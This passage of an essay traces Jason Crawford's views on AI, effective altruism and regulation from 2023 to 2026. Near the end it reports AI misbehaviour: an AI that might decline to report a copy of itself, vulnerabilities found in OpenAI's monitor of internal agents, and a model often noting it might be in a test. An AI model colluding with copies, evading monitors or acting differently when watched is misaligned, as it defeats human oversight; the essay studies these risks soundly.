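Many early readers were more interested in what Crawford had said about effective altruism than in his case against e/acc. One said that his only specific criticism of effective altruism was that he disliked its vibes, an awkward objection for an essay that accused e/acc of being little more than vibes. Another defended OpenAI's board with quotations from *Time*'s profile of Altman. According to two people familiar with the board's discussions, Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. If the dispute was about honesty and control, the directors were doing their job, however well or badly they handled it.

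In the note saying that his real subject was e/acc, Crawford added that the essay was not an argument against concern about existential risk. In the last of his three notes, he corrected his account of the views of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work. He had quoted a report by the news site Semafor that Tallinn was questioning whether to run companies on the philosophy of effective altruism. After a closer reading, Crawford thought Tallinn had been criticising schemes in which companies govern themselves. The correction improves the essay, because anyone who wants "sound governance" has to deal with the weakness of self-governance.

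One commenter found Crawford's views "suspiciously similar" to those of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, who had just published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. Someone, probably Crawford, replied on the forum, "I liked Vitalik's post and generally agree". The resemblance is unsurprising, since Buterin had commented on a draft of Crawford's 2022 essay about safety and both had been thinking about which technologies should come first.

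Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay is very harmful. But he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead it in the right direction. He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. This would save lives, and he thinks it would also help free societies, because a country that is hard to invade, such as Switzerland, can more easily govern itself well.

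Buterin treats AI as a special case because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake humans and might even cause their extinction, though he calls this a speculative hypothesis. He also worries that a dictator with a robot army would no longer need soldiers willing to fight and could start a war in a fit of temper. For the same reason, he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping for the best.

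Buterin therefore offers a rule for choosing what to speed up, which Crawford's November essay lacks. The rule depends on knowing whether an invention will help defenders more than attackers, and Ngo doubts that anyone can predict this. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) liked Buterin's essay but noted that it doesn't specify how to change markets so that money goes to the right technologies. Nielsen adds that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so markets tend to supply too little. This problem also applies to Crawford's argument. If a company bears the whole cost of making its AI safe and everyone else shares the benefit, it will have too little reason to let even excellent engineers finish the work.

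About six months after Andreessen's manifesto, The Stanford Review, a student publication, grouped Crawford with "decelerationist thinkers" who had voiced concerns about it. The writer quoted his line about safety with approval and took it to mean that people must recognise the dangers of moving too fast. The label is wrong. In the Roots of Progress digest sent out with the November essay, Crawford repeated someone's complaint that people were being asked to stop a major technology because of "pseudo-science". He added that he took safety seriously, but that the complaint summed up his view of calls to slow or pause AI. The mistake is easy to understand, because a reader who knows only that Crawford considers safety part of progress can't tell whether he would support slowing a technology down.

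The comment Crawford seems to have taken most seriously came from a reader named Robert, who asked how progress studies could become a philosophy on a par with effective altruism. Robert thought effective altruists had an advantage because they could trace their ideas to John Stuart Mill, and he suggested Ayn Rand as one ancestor for the progress movement. Crawford, who evidently wrote the reply, agreed that Rand's picture of scientists, inventors and business leaders as heroes was important, and conceded that progress studies needed "a more well-defined value system". He wrote that he had gestured at humanism as the basis for one, "but it needs much more".

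## Crawford's Techno-Humanist Manifesto and his views on AI, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023, Crawford had argued that safety is part of progress, but he had not worked out the system of values he thought the progress movement needed. He spent much of the next two years writing one, and he also said far more about AI policy than he had in his essay against e/acc.

### The Asterisk dialogue, June 2024

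Crawford gave his most specific views on AI in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an email exchange with Clara Collier, the editor in chief of Asterisk and an effective altruist. He wrote that AI creates risks, as every new technology does, and that people should actively look for and reduce them. He wanted models to be thoroughly tested before release and monitored afterwards, and he wanted something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to the safeguards it will need before its models reach certain dangerous abilities. He also wanted to harden society against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them.

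Crawford still opposed new agencies to regulate AI, especially any that had to approve systems before release. He also opposed licences for AI chips, chip clusters and training runs (the long computations that produce a model), and he called a global tracking system to enforce such licences "draconian". He doesn't say whether the law should require the testing he favours or what should happen when a model fails, so nothing on his list would stop a company that ignored a bad result.

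Crawford resists regulation mainly because he thinks progress is fragile. For most of history, periods of invention were short. The Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going, and he sees signs of a slowdown over roughly the last 50 years. He says effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, so that all their efforts against it might delay it by a decade or two at most. If progress is as fragile as he thinks, a clumsy regulation could stop it and restarting it would be very hard, whereas the regulation would do little lasting damage if the effective altruists are right.

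AI is an odd example of fragile progress, since Crawford notes in his later book that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into it and predicts that engineers will get past every technical obstacle. He does worry a lot about public opinion, and mentions a San Francisco crowd that had recently set fire to a Waymo self-driving car. Progress in AI could still be fragile if the threat is political, as it was for nuclear power, but then his case depends more on a forecast about politics than on the history of invention.

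Crawford and Collier also disagreed about p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Crawford said that people in the progress movement tend to refuse to give a number when there are too many "unknown unknowns". Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished known odds from odds that nobody can work out. Collier also criticised p(doom), because one person may use it to mean human extinction and another a future in which AIs keep humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve, and because the numbers can give a false sense of rigour.

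But she didn't accept that the question is unknowable. Most arguments for the danger start from existing AI systems and cover the next few years or decades. She wrote that invoking Knightian uncertainty here means saying that nobody can predict whether AI is heading for a singularity or for centuries of business as usual. Someone could argue that the case against doom is overwhelming, but they would have to defend that empirical claim with evidence.

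Collier seems to have the stronger argument, though Crawford could reply that AI's capabilities are easier to forecast than a catastrophe, which also depends on how people respond. Anyone who decides that AI calls for tests but not licences has made a rough judgement about the size of the danger, even if they haven't put a number on it.

They were closer on differential technological development. Crawford agreed that people "can and should" steer which technologies get built, but asked how anyone would know in advance which ones will do more good than harm. He heard a lot of abstract advocacy for the idea but not much analysis of particular fields. He thought that without such analysis, the advocacy turns into general calls to slow or stop a technology, as he saw happening with AI.

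Collier answered that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the idea because he thought bans wouldn't work, which left steering. Most of Esvelt's biosecurity projects, for example, involve building things, such as security protocols for DNA synthesis machines and observatories that detect viruses in wastewater. She also said Bostrom's essay now looks strange because he thought people might need to build advanced AI faster to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a great example of how hard it is to predict the future.

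Collier conceded that overregulating nuclear power in the United States had been a terrible mistake. The public's fear grew out of reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons and fallout, and she could easily imagine AI safety advocates setting off a similar overreaction. But she thought competent regulators could be good for an industry, and cited aviation as an example.

Crawford didn't respond to the example of aviation, although it is probably the hardest one for his position. Regulators approve aircraft designs before airlines can use them, and flying became very safe while the industry grew enormously. He could have answered that aviation regulators know how aircraft fail, after decades of investigating crashes, and that nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. That lack of knowledge would be a good reason to doubt a new agency's judgement, but also the companies' own tests.

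### What Crawford means by techno-humanism

Crawford announced his book on 8 July 2024, according to the date on the Roots of Progress Institute's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2024). In The Roots of Progress' *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he writes that movements begin with practice but need theory to stay coherent. He uses the economic historian Joel Mokyr's term "cultural entrepreneur" for the person who writes down a doctrine that a movement's followers can share. He had once planned to write a comprehensive history of progress first, as evidence for the philosophy.

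For Crawford, a techno-humanist values science, technology and industry for what they do for people's lives, not for their own sake. He takes his account of human flourishing from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose list includes life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge and love. Crawford adds a love for humanity and a reverence for what people have created. A techno-humanist therefore has a reason to oppose any technology that leaves people worse off.

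In *On "techno-humanism"*, Crawford (2024) says he wanted a name that conveyed that technology is valuable and that its central goal is human well-being. He looked for earlier uses of the word after thinking of it himself, and shared what he found with his paying subscribers. Harari had used it years before for something quite different, and Ngo had used it for his own philosophy nine months earlier.

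The definition leaves open how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Crawford had addressed this in the Asterisk dialogue, where he said he was neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He thinks each person has their own values, which overlap because humans share a biological nature, and that cooperation and trade grow out of what they have in common. He calls this a kind of enlightened egoism. He wants a world of progress for himself and everyone he cares about, "now or in the future".

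On this view, the huge numbers of possible future people that make Ngo's arithmetic lopsided would presumably count for much less. But an egoist still has reason to fear extinction, which would kill him and everyone he loves. Crawford's ethics therefore gives him a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, though probably not to accept a very long delay for a tiny reduction in risk.

The philosophy's other foundation is agency, people's ability to choose and shape their own lives. In The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*, Crawford lists the book's new ideas, including that the story of progress is the growth of human agency. He admits there are apparent counterexamples, such as the poor nutrition of early farmers.

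In his chapter on solutionism, published by Freethink, Crawford distinguishes it from "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Roads became safer through seat belts and air bags, but also through driver's education, licences and campaigns against drunk driving. He also grants that people have to trade speed against safety to get the most progress in human health.

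One of Crawford's examples shows that a legal duty to test can achieve little at first. In 1938 the United States began to require safety tests for new drugs, but the law couldn't specify how to run them. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working out how many animals to use, of which species and for how long, and published their guidelines in 1959. If AI evaluators need nearly as long to develop their methods, many generations of models will become obsolete before they finish.

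Another example supports the case for government action more than Crawford suggests. In the 1960s, clean air laws set carmakers a deadline for drastic cuts in exhaust pollution before engineers had found a practical way to make them. The companies began intensive research, and by 1975 catalytic converters were standard on new cars. By the early 1980s, emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96% from their 1960s levels. Crawford tells this mainly as a story of heroic engineering, which it was, but the engineers were working under a legal requirement.

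He draws a different lesson for new technologies. Governments and activists can help once a problem is visible, he says, but prevention depends on the researchers at the frontier, and he tells them "it is up to you to judge when it is ready". Here he comes closer than in his 2023 essay to saying who should decide whether a company is moving too fast, but he leaves the decision to people whose employers want to release the product.

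Crawford published the last chapter of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* online on 15 October 2025 (Crawford 2025). That December he announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version, which he expected in early 2027. His personal website still used the old title in August 2026, but a bookseller now lists the book as *The Progress Manifesto*, with a publication date of 4 May 2027. The publisher's description still presents techno-humanism as the book's philosophy.

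### AI and human agency

Crawford published the first part of his chapter on AI in July 2025. *AI can dramatically expand human agency* divides history into the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. By his figures, the world economy grew by less than 0.01% a year before farming. Growth then rose but stayed below 1% a year until industrialisation, which lifted it to somewhere between 1% and 10%. A fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and Crawford thinks AI is the technology most likely to start it, because it could do for mental work what engines did for physical work.

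He illustrates this with a calculation. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, roughly what 100 manual labourers could supply, and Crawford asks when each American could also have 100 assistants for mental work. He assumes that a human brain is equivalent to about one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations per second) and that the stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips will keep doubling every ten months. On those assumptions, it would happen in about 2037, after the stock had grown more than 20,000-fold from the end of 2024. The calculation covers only computing power, not how good the assistants would be.

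Crawford expected AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because people have to adapt it to each new job. He also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Adoption may still be slow, but people will have less time than he assumed to learn how to supervise these systems.

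Crawford envisions humans moving up into management. A software engineer leads a team of AI engineers, and a writer edits the work of AI journalists. Once AI can do those jobs too, many more people become chief executives of small companies staffed by AI. Eventually AI can run the companies, and humanity becomes "the board of directors for the economy and the world", setting the goals and checking whether the AIs meet them.

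The danger Crawford discusses at greatest length is that people will let AI think, decide and live for them. He compares this to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after fat, complacent humans and hide the truth from them. Because Crawford values agency and not only comfort, he has a reason to reject their way of life even though it is comfortable.

He also responds to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper in which Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans could lose their ability to influence the world, even to the point where they can't keep themselves alive. AI could do so much work, so fast and in such complicated ways, that nobody could oversee it. Crawford replies that technology has always helped people cope with the changes it brings, and that AI can summarise information, make predictions and guide ordinary people through a legal system they already can't understand.

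Crawford writes that the result will be "accelerating empowerment" if "we get AI right". To get it right, people must make the final decisions themselves, demand reasons for an AI's advice, check facts and replace models that perform badly. AIs that act on their own should submit regular reports, undergo audits and be able to blow the whistle on dangerous or unethical tasks. Developers also have to design for users who take an active role. Crawford cites evidence that students who use ChatGPT without guidance learn less, because by default it does the work for them.

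Other AIs would do much of the checking. One could write a computer program and another test it, or several could debate a question before a panel of AI judges. Crawford recognizes that an AI might decline to report a copy of itself, so he wants a variety of models and warns that a single dominant one would be a single point of failure. Variety would help against errors that only one model makes, but it would help less if different companies' models had learned the same bad habits from similar training.

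Competition is a harder problem for his plan. A company whose human owner reads the reports and questions the advice will be slower than one whose owner approves everything, and customers may well prefer the faster company. Each owner would then have a reason to supervise a little less, even if all of them wanted humans to stay in charge. Crawford mostly asks people to behave like good managers, which doesn't remove that pressure.

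Crawford (2026), in *The Roots of Progress*, describes six weeks of building software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He suggested starting with a written specification, but the tool replied that this sounded like too much process, so he let it go ahead without one. The app became buggy, and he found that the tool hadn't been writing automated tests, a very basic practice. He fixed this by training his agents to follow better practices, which he said he could do because of his nearly twenty years in the technology industry.

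So human management worked, at least with an expert in charge. But with three or four agents running in parallel, reviewing their work and deciding what came next took all his attention. He was delighted to make progress "at the speed of my own review and decision-making". For a company with thousands of agents, that speed would be the bottleneck, and the obvious way to go faster would be to review less.

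Crawford says much less about AIs that deliberately resist control. His ideal AI employees work conscientiously, "doing whatever you ask", which assumes that developers have solved misalignment. For rogue actors, including AIs acting alone, he relies on law enforcement. That would be enough against an AI that police could find and shut down with the help of their own AI. Two years earlier, he said he had no solutions for an AI resembling a superior species, and better management would not solve that problem.

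### The Harvard dialogue, November 2025

On 5 November 2025, Crawford discussed his outlook at Harvard with two critics of the AI industry. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, the organisers divided the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and sceptics. Crawford presumably represented the accelerationists, an awkward position for someone who had written against e/acc. According to Alma Mater's report on the event, *AI Triad*, he said that an intelligence age might sustain growth of 20% a year, and that AI could be very good for people if they managed it well.

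Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, agreed with much of this. But he argued that even a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify precautions, just as nobody should board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. He called for more openness from AI companies, outside audits and testing before release, which Crawford had also called for, but not yet for heavy regulation. They differed more over speed, because McGrail thought companies were caught in a race and suggested that government might need to moderate the pace.

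McGrail's argument also shows why Crawford's refusal to estimate p(doom) matters. Someone who rejects the 10% figure can reject the comparison with the plane, but still has to decide whether AI development should go ahead.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the direction of the whole industry. She said a few giant companies had defined progress in AI as ever larger scale, which only they could afford, and that this was bad for markets, democracy and national security. Like Crawford, she worried about single points of failure. He wanted many models so that they could check each other, but she doubted that the present market would produce real independence, and wanted to revisit research paths from before the current race. If she is right, Crawford's plan for AI checks and balances may need much stronger action against concentrated power than he has proposed.

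### Misalignment and independent testers in 2026

In February 2026 Crawford commented on *The Hot Mess of AI*, an Anthropic paper suggesting that if powerful AIs tend to be incoherent, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford doubted that this would hold up as AI improved. He wrote that the more coherent developers make AI, the better it will be at pursuing the wrong goal. He thought people had underrated the industrial accident scenario, but that this didn't make the classic scenario of an AI pursuing a wrong goal "any less worrying than before".

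The comment makes it hard to class Crawford with people who dismiss the risk of misaligned AI. It also makes the testing he recommended to Collier in 2024 more important. He said then that he thought of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, as "sort of like the Underwriters Laboratories for AI".

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is Crawford's favourite example of technical safety work. When electricity began to cause fires in the late 19th century, American fire insurers sponsored UL to test electrical products. Its engineers bent and stretched wires, and soaked them in water to see whether the current leaked. In one test, a cheap toaster caught fire within six minutes. They also inspected factories and bought goods on the open market, in case manufacturers had sent in unusually good samples. Buyers came to value the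 UL label enough to pay more for products that carried it, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for the tests.

AI evaluators gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

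METR's *Updates* (2026) describes a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR also published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR is more independent than UL was in one respect, since it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses substantial free access to their models. But it has less leverage. UL could withhold a label that customers looked for, and the insurers behind it lost money whenever it missed a fire hazard. If METR publishes a critical report, the company can still release the model. Anthropic compared the six METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for regulators with legal powers, which are close to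 the kind of agency Crawford opposes for AI.

AI models also differ from products such as toasters that UL tested, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The same February digest in which Crawford discussed misalignment included Apollo Research's attempt to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo considered the results weak evidence either way and gave no formal assessment.
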